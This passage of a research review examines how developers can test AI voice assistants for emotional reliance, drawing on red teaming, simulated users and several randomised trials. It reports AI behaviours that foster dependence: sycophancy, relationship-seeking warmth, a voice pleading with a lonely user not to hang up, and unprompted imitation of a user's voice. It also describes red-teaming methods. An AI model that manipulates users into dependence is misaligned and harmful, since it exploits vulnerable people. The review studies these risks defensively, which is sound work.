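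The figures also hold only if someone notices every sign. In Nguyen and colleagues' transcripts, only 9.8 percent of users' messages contained a behaviour linked to overreliance, even though the transcripts came from companion apps. A reviewer who samples a few messages from each session could easily miss these behaviours.

### What red teaming does well

Red teaming works best when one example is enough to justify a fix. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. A single clear recording proves that a model can do this, however rarely it does. In response, OpenAI built a classifier that checks the voice while the model is speaking and blocks the reply if it strays from the approved voices. In the company's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation.

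Developers can also judge some behaviour that encourages reliance without running a trial. For example, if a tester can get the voice to plead with a lonely user not to hang up, the developer can decide from that alone that it shouldn't. Red-teaming before safety training, as OpenAI did with GPT-Live, also shows which of these behaviours the model produces by default and which it produces only when testers push for them.

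Human testers are better than a transcript grader at noticing some of these risks. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes Microsoft's experience, argues that testers must ask whether an output makes them uncomfortable, and that only people can judge the full range of ways users might interact with a system. With a voice, the discomfort may come entirely from the delivery. "All right, bye then" reads as harmless in a transcript, but a tester would notice if the voice sounded hurt.

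While testing GPT-4o, OpenAI also saw anecdotal evidence that safeguards worked less well when background noise, echoes or interruptions disturbed the audio. Testers of GPT-Live could check whether it still responds well to a distressed user who keeps talking over it.

Developers can reuse useful findings from a red-teaming exercise after it ends. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI took testers' prompts for its image generator DALL-E 3, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used the enlarged set as a repeatable automated test. A developer could do the same with conversations in which a voice encouraged someone to depend on it.

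Testers' instructions need care because they influence what an exercise finds. Feffer and colleagues had an AI system attack five text models under 45 sets of instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 percent when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1 percent) than when they did not (18.7 percent). For psychological harm, naming one specific harm worked best. Human testers may respond differently, but asking them to make the voice guilt-trip a user who wants to leave is probably more productive than giving them a definition of emotional reliance. If testers weren't told to look for a kind of harm, finding few examples of it is weak evidence that the model rarely produces it.

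### Making red teaming longer

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) criticises current methods for missing harms that emerge through prolonged interaction or affect particular groups. One response is to recruit more widely, as in the public red teaming described in *Reality Check* (2025), where members of the public test a system alongside experts. These testers are more like ordinary users, but including them doesn't help detect harms that develop slowly unless they keep testing over a long period.

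Keeping testers for longer is practical, since three of the exercises in Feffer and colleagues' review lasted weeks. GPT-4o's red teaming ran for nearly four months, easily long enough for some testers to use one version for four weeks, although they got the real app only in the final phase. To test for attachment, the developer would give testers ordinary accounts with memory switched on, ask them to use the voice for their own purposes on most days, and keep deliberate probing to separate sessions. It would then end their access and ask how they felt about losing it. A remark like "This is our last day together" would be much easier to interpret if someone had followed up with the tester the next week.

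A diary would add some of what the conversations leave out. Each evening, testers could note when they used the voice, what for, how they felt afterwards and who else they spoke to that day. If Ruth wrote "too tired to ring Anne" five Sundays in a row and talked to the assistant each of those days, an assessor would know what to ask her about. But people forget entries, and writing about an attachment every night may change it. Diaries would also not replace a comparison group. OpenAI did not report using diaries with either GPT-4o or GPT-Live.

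Researchers have put more work into simulated users, which can produce months of conversation in an afternoon. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) has language models play therapy patients whose simulated thoughts and feelings change over several sessions. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a simulated patient starts with everyday stress and moves gradually towards subjects where the chatbot might overstep, so that no single message triggers a refusal. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) bases its scenarios on documented cases of harm and finds that certain models made outcomes worse in more than 70 percent of some high-risk scenarios.

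Simulations are particularly useful for catching supportive replies that cause harm. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) warns that validation and empathy, which people usually consider helpful, can strengthen the mechanisms of mental illness in vulnerable users. A single validating reply looks harmless, so the pattern may appear only over a long exchange.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced new evaluation methods that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In related work on context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI says that recognising risks that become clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge. That work focuses on self-harm and harm to others. Emotional reliance is arguably harder to recognise, since it may never produce an alarming message.

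It is unclear how well simulated users represent real ones. *SimAI* (2026) ran prolonged conversations between 42 simulated vulnerable users and three models, including GPT-4o, but does not establish whether its findings apply to role-play by experts or to real conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) warns that simulations which misrepresent people can lead to invalid conclusions, and proposes a way to check them against real dialogues. To test a voice model, a simulated user would also have to hesitate, interrupt and sound lonely. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that tests using synthetic speech may not capture intonation, background noise or people talking over each other.

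Developers can program a simulated user to say that it can't sleep without the assistant, then check whether the model encourages this reliance or suggests calling a friend. But a simulated user has no real relationships to withdraw from, and the developers decide how attached it becomes, so even a thousand simulated months cannot show how many real users would become this reliant.

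## How attachment changes between the first session and the fourth week

The most detailed study so far of how real people's feelings about an AI system change over a month is the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. They varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged friendship with participants and asked them the same questions each week. The conversations were all in text, so the trial is evidence about the effect of time but not of voice.

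### Controlling how hard a model seeks a relationship

Relationship-seeking behaviour is conduct by an AI that invites a personal bond. In this trial it included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of being invested in the user. Changing the model's instructions is an imprecise way to vary this behaviour, because it is hard to write a prompt that makes a model exactly half as friendly as another prompt does. Users can also talk a model out of its instructions.

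Kirk and colleagues instead used a steering vector to vary how relationship-seeking Meta's Llama-3.1-70B was. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer. If the activations are *h* and the vector is *v*, the next layer receives *h* + λ*v*, where the multiplier λ sets the strength of the effect. At λ = 0, the model behaves as usual. At 1, relationship-seeking is at full strength. At −1, the researchers subtract the vector, and the model becomes cold and formal.

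Language models wrote about 16,000 examples for training the vector. Each example paired a relationship-seeking reply with a reserved one. Training changed only the vector, not the rest of the model, until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the reserved ones less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse.

An automated grader scored replies from steered and prompted models for relationship-seeking on a scale of 1 to 10. Raising the steering strength λ by one unit raised the score by 2.39 points, while an equivalent step in the wording of a prompt raised it by 1.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. Some of that gap may come from the models rather than the method. A test of stability is more convincing evidence for steering. Halfway through a conversation, simulated users asked the model to change its manner, for example to act more like a tool. The prompted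 models' scores moved by about four points, and the steered model's by less than a quarter of a point. Stability matters in a trial because a participant who talked a warm model into being businesslike would in effect have switched groups. However, the researchers ran this test at λ = ±1.5, which is stronger than any dose they used in the randomised trials.

In a calibration study, 297 people confirmed that higher doses seemed more relationship-seeking, with little loss of coherence. The vector also increased sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, from 36.9 percent on the researchers' tests at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 percent at 1.5. So people with the warmer models probably got more agreement as well as more friendliness, and the trials cannot separate the effects of the two.

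### Two trials, one of them a single session

For the main trial, the researchers recruited a sample of 2,028 UK adults that matched the census for age, gender and race. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They rated it after each conversation and answered questions about attachment on Fridays. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91 percent stayed to the end, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

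In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one session, and 87 percent of them returned for another survey about a month later. Participants in both trials came from the same pool, but the researchers did not randomly assign them to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within either one.

Most results below compare the two positive doses (the "warm" models) with the two negative doses (the "cold" models). This contrast is larger than the one a developer faces when choosing between an ordinary voice and a slightly friendlier one.

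### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the desire to have it again. The two usually go together, but a long-term smoker may crave cigarettes and hardly enjoy them. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people how engaging and likeable the model was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each Friday, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

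People found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people getting used to the cold models. A first-session test would therefore have underrated the cold models as well as overrated the warm ones. People found both kinds about equally helpful throughout.

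Separation distress, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all the groups, including people using cold models, and each additional unit of λ added 0.61 points a week. Averaged over the month, distress was 6 points higher with warm models than with cold ones.

The final week drove the rise, so the weekly average makes it look steadier than it was. By then people were about to lose access to the model, which in effect changed what the question meant. In the first three weeks, conversations that were "finished this week" would start again on Monday, but in the fourth week they would not. The trial can't distinguish attachment that took four weeks to grow from attachment that was already there in the second week but that nothing had yet revealed. A developer could test this by ending people's access at randomly chosen points. If those who lost the voice after one week were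 as sad as those who lost it after four, the length of use would matter less than it seems to here.

Everyone faced the same ending, so the ending alone does not explain why distress rose faster with warmer models. But that extra rise was small and only just statistically significant.

Over the same weeks, people's sense of being understood by the model and connected to it fell by 1.70 points a week, and faster with warmer models. This is the main reason to doubt that the growing sadness was like the deepening of a friendship. The first excitement fades in a friendship too, but people normally come to feel better understood.

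Participants differed in ways the averages don't show. Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trends in liking and separation distress, and grouped people by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23 percent of users who liked the model less but wanted it more have been described as showing signals of dependency formation. That label sounds more clinical than it is, because users were sorted only by the direction of each trend, so someone whose ratings barely moved could fall into this group. The difference between randomised groups is more informative. Warm models produced about one extra person with this pattern for every 23 users, compared with cold models. Discussing emotional topics with a warm model produced one extra for every 11, compared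 with discussing politics with a cold model.

### What people talked about mattered too

Reliance covered acting on the model's advice and wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions. Emotional topics raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 2.7 for warm models. The effect of emotional topics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a related shift in preference from human support towards AI among people who had daily personal conversations in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

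Developers can choose how warm a voice sounds, but they cannot control what people will tell it. A trial in which testers ask only practical questions, such as about recipes and train times, will therefore probably underestimate reliance, however long it lasts.

Memory, by contrast, had surprisingly little effect. People noticed it, rating the model's recall of earlier conversations at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. It made the model seem slightly more like a friend, but did not affect how much people liked it or how healthy they were afterwards. This is some evidence against the idea that an assistant that remembers events in a user's life fosters more attachment than one that only sounds warm. However, the memory consisted of summaries covering four weeks at most, and ChatGPT users may have years of history.

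### Saying goodbye

It is easy to say you are sad, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44 percent did it. Their average separation distress was 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who finished immediately.

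The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which would put the single-session rate at roughly 28 percent. If more than a quarter of people say goodbye to a chatbot they just met, much of this behaviour must be politeness. Many people also said goodbye to the coldest model, which is partly why the overall difference between warm and cold models was not significant. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8 percent felt more negative towards it afterwards, about five times the share at any other level of warmth.

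The dose affected goodbyes after a month of use, but not after one session. Two other effects of warm models also appeared only with repeated use. After a month, people who had talked to warm models rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people who had talked to cold ones. They were also 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is actually conscious, though most still thought it was not. In the single-session trial, these differences a month later were 1.3 and 0.9 points, and neither was significant.

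People's view of the model as a tool or a friend, by contrast, shifted within the first week. Warm models moved it 14 points towards "friend", one of the largest effects in the study, and the difference did not change significantly after that week. Anthropomorphism may therefore settle within days, while some signs of attachment take longer to appear or appear only when the interactions end. A one-week test could measure anthropomorphism adequately and still miss those signs of attachment.

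### The peak at moderate intensity

Engagement, attachment, seeing the model as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked when the model was moderately relationship-seeking (around λ = 0.5) and were lower at the full dose. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. Excessive displays of emotion, or stories about a life the model has never had, may put people off. The trial tested only five doses, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

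Red teamers can easily notice a gushing voice, and users may reject it anyway. The voice that users become most attached to is likely to be one that most testers would call pleasantly friendly.

Commercial models are already close to that level. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a 10-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, and the median model released in 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28, which is closer to the peak than unsteered Llama. The scores are based on one text reply per prompt, so they don't measure tone of voice. GPT-Live is too recent to be included.

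### No benefit to psychosocial health

Attachment would be less worrying if it made people better off. The researchers gave participants standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connectedness before and after the month, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The effects of warm and cold models on emotional health differed by no more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. For social health, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations in favour of warm models, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10. People felt better immediately after talking to a warm model, but this effect shrank over the month.

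Emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones did, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed politics for a month ended up somewhat better off, and those who discussed their feelings for a month ended up about the same. Kirk and colleagues reasonably interpret this as a missed opportunity rather than direct harm, but their interpretation depends on comparing people in separate trials, and they did not randomly assign people between those trials.

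These null results are fairly precise for the average user but provide little evidence about rare harm. If one person in 1,000 got worse by two standard deviations, the average would move by 0.002 standard deviations, far too little for any trial of this size to detect.

The null result also applies only to a general-purpose model that the researchers had made more or less friendly. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues tested an AI programme built for psychological support on 977 students over 12 weeks, and it reduced anxiety and improved well-being more than either group therapy or a waiting list (*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, 2026). Friendliness alone seems to achieve less. In a two-week trial with 296 new students, a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend reduced loneliness no more than writing a one-sentence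 diary entry did, while texting a randomly chosen fellow student did reduce it (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026).

### What this means for first impressions

If a developer had used the first session of this trial to choose between a warm model and a cold one, the warm model would have won clearly on engagement, tied on helpfulness and improved people's mood. Those ratings would not have shown that most of its lead would disappear, or that its users would be sadder to lose it without being any healthier for having used it. Developers also often train models on preferences from single conversations, so the same bias can enter a model long before anyone tests it.

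People's first impressions correctly predicted which model they would find more engaging at the end of the month, and were wrong mainly about how much more engaging. A developer could find out how much of a new voice's advantage is novelty by asking the same preference question again in the fourth week, which adds little work once the trial is running.

These effects may be larger or smaller in a product like GPT-Live. Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, which is far weaker than current models, paid people to chat with it, and had them pick subjects from a menu. The largest difference is that the study used text instead of speech, so its results don't show whether people would tire of a voice sooner than of a writing style or find it harder to give up.

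### The Replika trial

In a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to exchange typed messages with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Participants provided screenshots as proof, and 155 finished. The results seem more reassuring at first glance, because the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the activity's perceived effect on their relationships. However, the Replika group reported more desire for company and support after one week and after two, though not at the end.

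Replika also did not prove habit-forming for most people. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who responded (22 percent) had kept using it after the trial ended, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players (62 percent) who had kept playing their game. Only six of the chatbot users were still talking to Replika by then.

These findings are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues. The two trials largely agree on health, since neither found that a befriending chatbot made people's social lives better or worse on average. Guingrich and Graziano did not ask people each week how sad they were to stop, so they could have missed the kind of attachment Kirk and colleagues observed. The trials also made different comparisons, one between a companion chatbot and a word game, and the other between warm and cold versions of a chatbot.

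The Replika trial had 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, so it had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It can therefore rule out a large average effect on social health, but not the smaller effects that Kirk and colleagues could look for.

The Replika trial has better evidence than Kirk and colleagues' study on whether people keep using an AI companion. Kirk and colleagues asked people whether they would seek AI companionship in future, then took the model away. In the Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano left people free to carry on, and most did not. Evidently, people can be sad at a goodbye, or say they might want an AI companion, without going on to use one. But people may also find it easier to give up a chatbot that a researcher assigned to them than one they chose themselves.

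Guingrich and Graziano found that people who started with a stronger desire for company attributed more human qualities to Replika, and that people who attributed more human qualities to it reported a greater effect on their relationships, usually a positive one. The researchers suggest that chatbots influence people's social lives through anthropomorphism. That is plausible, but they did not vary anthropomorphism experimentally, and the same people supplied both ratings. Attributing more human qualities to Replika was not significantly associated with scores on the separate social health questionnaire. Even word-game players who saw their game as more humanlike reported more social impact from it, which suggests that some people just give higher ratings.

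### Beyond the fourth week

Four weeks may still be too short to detect growing dependence. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up 114 people a year after a five-week trial in which some had used chatbots daily for social and emotional conversations and others had carried on as normal. Dependence on AI had not measurably increased by the end of the trial. A year later it had risen from 6.3 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20, although people's attitudes towards AI had become less positive. This resembles the pattern of falling liking and rising wanting, but the two original groups no longer differed significantly, so the assigned conversations can't explain the increase. AI had also become a bigger part of everyday life over that year.

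Other year-long studies point towards harm, but they observed people who chose their own level of use. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness led people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may have made them lonelier. In *Living with AI Companions*, sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being among Character.AI users, but only 37 percent of the original participants answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for the dropouts statistically, which helps only if their model of who dropped out is right.

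Suh and colleagues also found that using AI to manage feelings may be an early sign of problematic use, such as losing sleep or hiding the habit from family. Problematic use a year later was more closely tied to managing feelings with AI than to how often people used it, even among people who had originally wanted AI mainly for information and learning. Participants reported the problems and the emotional use in the same survey, so either could have come first.

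## A 28-day randomised trial of voice and text

Kirk and colleagues' trial and the Replika trial both lasted for weeks, but their participants only typed. The best evidence on spoken conversation over a similar period comes from a trial that MIT and OpenAI ran with ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first reported in March 2025 that people who talked to ChatGPT became slightly less dependent on it than people who typed, although this advantage shrank with heavier use. The revised paper no longer reports any significant effect of voice.

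### Three ways of talking, three kinds of conversation

The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day, with no upper limit, for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging and expressive one. They also randomly assigned whether each person got a personal topic by email each day, got a non-personal topic, or could talk about anything.

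Combining the two factors gives nine groups. The final analysis covered 981 people, or about 109 per group and 327 for each of the three modes (text, neutral voice and engaging voice). MIT Media Lab said the trial aimed to find out how features such as the model's personality and modality (text or voice) affect users, so the effect of voice was a main question.

Nearly half of the participants already typed to ChatGPT at least a few times a week, but 70 percent had never used its voice mode. The trial therefore partly compared a familiar way of using ChatGPT with a new one, and four weeks may not have been long enough for the novelty of voice to wear off.

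### The four outcome scales

Fang and colleagues measured four outcomes with questionnaires and averaged each person's answers into scores. The last column of the table shows how much a score changes when someone moves one answer by one step, for example from "never" to "rarely".

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | Meaning of a high score | One answer, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 questions | 1 to 4 | Often feeling left out or short of company | 0.13 |
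| Socialising | Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 questions | 0 to 5 | Having many relatives and friends to see, confide in and ask for help | 0.17 |
| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale, 9 questions | 1 to 5 | Feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when apart from it | 0.11 |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, 11 questions | 1 to 5 | Using it compulsively, for example being preoccupied with it or unable to cut down | 0.09 |

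A high score is good for socialising and bad for the other three.

The socialising scale is poorly suited to a four-week trial. In its standard wording, participants report how many relatives and friends they see or hear from at least once a month. A participant who went from ringing her sister every Sunday to ringing once a month would give the same answer.

### What the first version reported

At equal usage, people with the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower on emotional dependence than people with text, and people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower. Both differences are very small on a scale from 1 to 5. The 0.11 gap is equivalent to each person with the engaging voice changing one of nine answers by one step, and the 0.07 gap is equivalent to about two in three people with the neutral voice doing so.

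The advantage of voice over text shrank as people used the chatbot more, especially for the neutral voice. Heavier use was also associated with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and with less socialising, whichever version people used.

The type of conversation also seemed to matter. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower dependence, while non-personal ones were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. These dependence results are hard to reconcile with Kirk and colleagues' finding that emotional topics increased reliance on the model, though the two trials addressed different questions about reliance.

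The paper itself contains reasons to doubt the voice result. Its mixed-effects model, which accounts for the similarity between repeated answers from the same person, showed no significant effect of voice. The regression that included time spent has 4,896 degrees of freedom (the number of data points minus the number of estimated quantities), but only 981 people took part. Five rows per participant would make 4,905, and subtracting nine estimated quantities gives 4,896, so the analysis seems to have counted each participant as five different people.

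That would make the results look more certain than they are. If a person's five rows carried the same information, the true standard errors would be √5, or about 2.2, times the reported ones. A coefficient reported as three standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence of an effect, would be only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence.

### What the revised version reports

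The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of mode or conversation type on any of the four outcomes. It does report that both the model and its users behaved differently across groups, and it keeps the earlier finding that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. MIT's page for the revised paper names no journal, and a follow-up in August 2026 still cited it as a preprint.

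A developer should therefore not cite this trial as evidence that a voice protects users from dependence. It isn't good evidence that voices are harmless either. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison of two modes has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, but would usually miss one of 0.1. For a comparison of two of the nine groups to have the same chance, the difference would have to be about 0.38 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's starting scores would make both comparisons somewhat more sensitive.

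### Does heavier use make people lonelier?

Most press coverage focused on time spent using ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier, based on this trial and OpenAI's accompanying analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang said the researchers were wary of people concluding that heavier use is necessarily bad.

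That caution is justified, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not how long participants used the chatbot. Loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot more. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week of the trial may become lonelier, see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT for longer, without the chatbot having caused any of it. The correlation is still a useful warning sign, since a developer can see which users talk the most, but it doesn't show that getting them to talk less would help.

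"Heavier use" was also light by the standards of a real product. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, or about 2 hours and 20 minutes over the whole trial, which was close to the minimum the researchers had asked for. If Ruth's drive takes half an hour and she works five shifts a week, she talks to her assistant for longer than that every week. The regressions also measure use in standard deviations instead of minutes, so a developer can't tell from them how much worse the outcomes are for each extra ten minutes a day.

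To find out whether usage time itself does harm, an experimenter would have to randomise it, for example by limiting some people to 10 minutes a day and others to an hour.

### Why adjusting for time spent can distort the comparison

Comparing voice with text "at equal usage" can be misleading. The version people were assigned affected how long they used it, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can create a difference where there is none.

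Suppose 200 people use text and 200 use a voice. In each group, 100 people are lonely and have a dependence score of 3, and 100 are not lonely and have a score of 2. The voice makes people talk longer but has no effect on anyone's score. With text, 60 of the lonely people and 20 of the others talk for more than ten minutes a day. With the voice, 90 of the lonely people and 60 of the others do.

| | Average dependence, long talkers | Average dependence, short talkers | Average dependence, everyone |
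|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.75 (80 people) | 2.33 (120 people) | 2.50 |
| Voice | 2.60 (150 people) | 2.20 (50 people) | 2.50 |
| Apparent effect of voice | −0.15 | −0.13 | 0 |

Among people who talk for similar lengths of time, the voice seems to reduce dependence by about 0.14 points, although it has no effect on it. This is because only fairly lonely people type to a chatbot for more than ten minutes, while the voice keeps less lonely people talking that long too, which lowers the average loneliness of long talkers. Short talkers with the voice are also less lonely than short talkers with text, because the voice has turned most of the lonely ones into long talkers.

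The numbers are invented, but the false effect is slightly larger than the effects Fang and colleagues reported in the first version. The bias would go in the opposite direction if a voice made people talk less.

Adjusting for time spent talking can also hide a real harm. If an engaging voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, comparing people who talked for equally long removes the effect the developer is looking for. The right comparison is between everyone who was given the voice and everyone who was given text, however long they talked. Time spent is worth reporting as a separate outcome.

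### Other limits of the comparison

Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can compare versions of ChatGPT with each other but not with having no chatbot. A change shared by all nine groups could come from ChatGPT, the time of year, or a month of answering questions about loneliness.

Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use. An analysis that treats this score as the starting point will miss any change during that week. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the whole shift towards seeing the model as a friend happened in the first week. It makes little sense to ask people whether they miss a chatbot they have never used, but about half of Fang and colleagues' participants already used ChatGPT regularly, so the researchers could have asked those participants about dependence before the trial began.

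Because prompts set the two voices, a difference between them could also have come from wording instead of tone.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, or 39 percent. Of those who enrolled, 1,911 completed the first survey and 1,394 completed the four weeks. The researchers excluded 644 people for missing daily tasks, 535 for missing the first or last survey, and 101 for using the chatbot too little. They had registered these rules in advance, which prevents them from choosing exclusions to suit the results but doesn't keep the groups comparable. If a flat voice bores people and they stop talking to it, the rules remove more people from that group and leave those who liked it. The researchers also excluded 29 people who had been given a voice but typed instead, which could only shrink the voice groups.

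### People began to prefer AI for personal matters

In August 2026, Shi and colleagues examined a different question about the same 981 people. Before and after the 28 days, participants had said whether they would choose a chatbot, a person online, a person face to face, or several of these for various purposes, including talking about personal issues.

The share of participants choosing AI for personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. The change depended on what participants had talked about.

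| Assigned conversations | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after | Chose a human, before | Chose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The trial had no group without a chatbot, but the non-personal group partly makes up for this. People in that group also used ChatGPT every day and filled in the same surveys, and their preferences hardly changed, so neither the surveys nor mere exposure to AI can explain the shift in the other groups. Open-ended conversations, which are the closest to ordinary use, moved people towards AI almost as much as personal ones did. Their effect on choosing a human was smaller and not significant compared with the non-personal group.

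The table shows that 31.6 percent of the personal group chose AI before the trial, compared with 20.2 percent of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, random assignment would make the three groups this uneven only about 3 times in 1,000. The exclusions may have skewed them. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preference and still found that the odds of choosing AI afterwards were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. However, groups that differed this much in initial preference may also have differed in other ways.

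This result is the closest the trial comes to showing that AI displaces other people, and the dependence scale did not detect it. One explanation is that a person can come to prefer AI for certain conversations without needing it or missing it. Whether that is harmful depends on whom they stop confiding in. The result is also a stated preference, and nobody checked whom participants turned to in the following months. The last survey came at the end of a month of daily use, when ChatGPT would have been fresh in their minds.

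Shi and colleagues treated the difference between text and voice as outside the question of their paper, so these figures combine the two.

The researchers also had language models look for 13 behaviours in the transcripts. Twelve predicted a later preference for AI over humans. Among the model's behaviours, validating the user's feelings was most strongly linked to choosing AI, with an increase of one standard deviation associated with about twice the odds. However, the researchers did not randomise these behaviours, and someone who brings more problems to a chatbot will get more validation from it. A developer would need an experiment to find out whether a voice that validated less would shift fewer people towards AI.

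### Even five minutes changed what people said they wanted

The same paper includes two experiments in which people typed for five minutes about a recent emotional experience. Participants first said whether they would rather talk to an AI or to another participant, and the researchers then assigned them to one or the other regardless of their answer. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. The human partner was always a stranger, so the result is weak evidence of how people would choose between an AI and a friend.

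This kind of shift can evidently appear in a single session, unlike the sadness at parting that Kirk and colleagues measured. A short test can detect the shift but can't show whether it lasts.

The experiments also found that people rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. A language model judged the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted an AI, so the difference came from how people received them. People who volunteer to test a new AI voice are probably keener on AI than most, so they will probably rate it more highly than other users would. A developer can at least ask testers beforehand whether they would rather talk to an AI or a person, and report the results separately for those who would have preferred a person.

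### Running such a trial before a launch

A developer deciding whether to release a voice has a narrower question than Fang and colleagues had, and can answer it with fewer groups. Three are enough: one using the new voice, one using the voice it would replace, and one using no voice assistant during the trial. Comparing the two voices bears most directly on the launch decision. The third group shows whether both voices are harmful, which comparing them only with each other would miss.

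Four weeks is a sensible minimum for the trial, given how much changed in the last week of Kirk and colleagues' trial, and eight would be better. Participants should use the voice as they like, without a daily quota, because people given a five-minute quota mostly use it for five minutes. The developer should measure loneliness and social contact before anyone hears the voice, and again a month after access ends. Counting calls and meetings in the past week would be a more sensitive measure of social contact than asking about the past month.

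The number of people needed rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. The table shows the sample sizes that give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. The last column assumes that only 39 percent of those who enrol are included in the analysis, as in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People analysed per group | People enrolled per group |
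|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 1,020 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 4,060 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 16,250 |

Keeping people in the trial is much cheaper than replacing them. If 91 percent stayed, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the developer would need about 1,730 people per group for the middle row instead of 4,060. The developer should also ask everyone to complete the final survey, including those who stopped using the voice after three days, and count everyone in their assigned group.

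Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially attracted to it, had higher emotional dependence and problematic use. These are correlations, but they suggest which users might be more vulnerable. If 5 percent of adults are very lonely, a group of 1,570 contains about 80 of them, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. With 400 very lonely people in each group, the developer could detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations among them.

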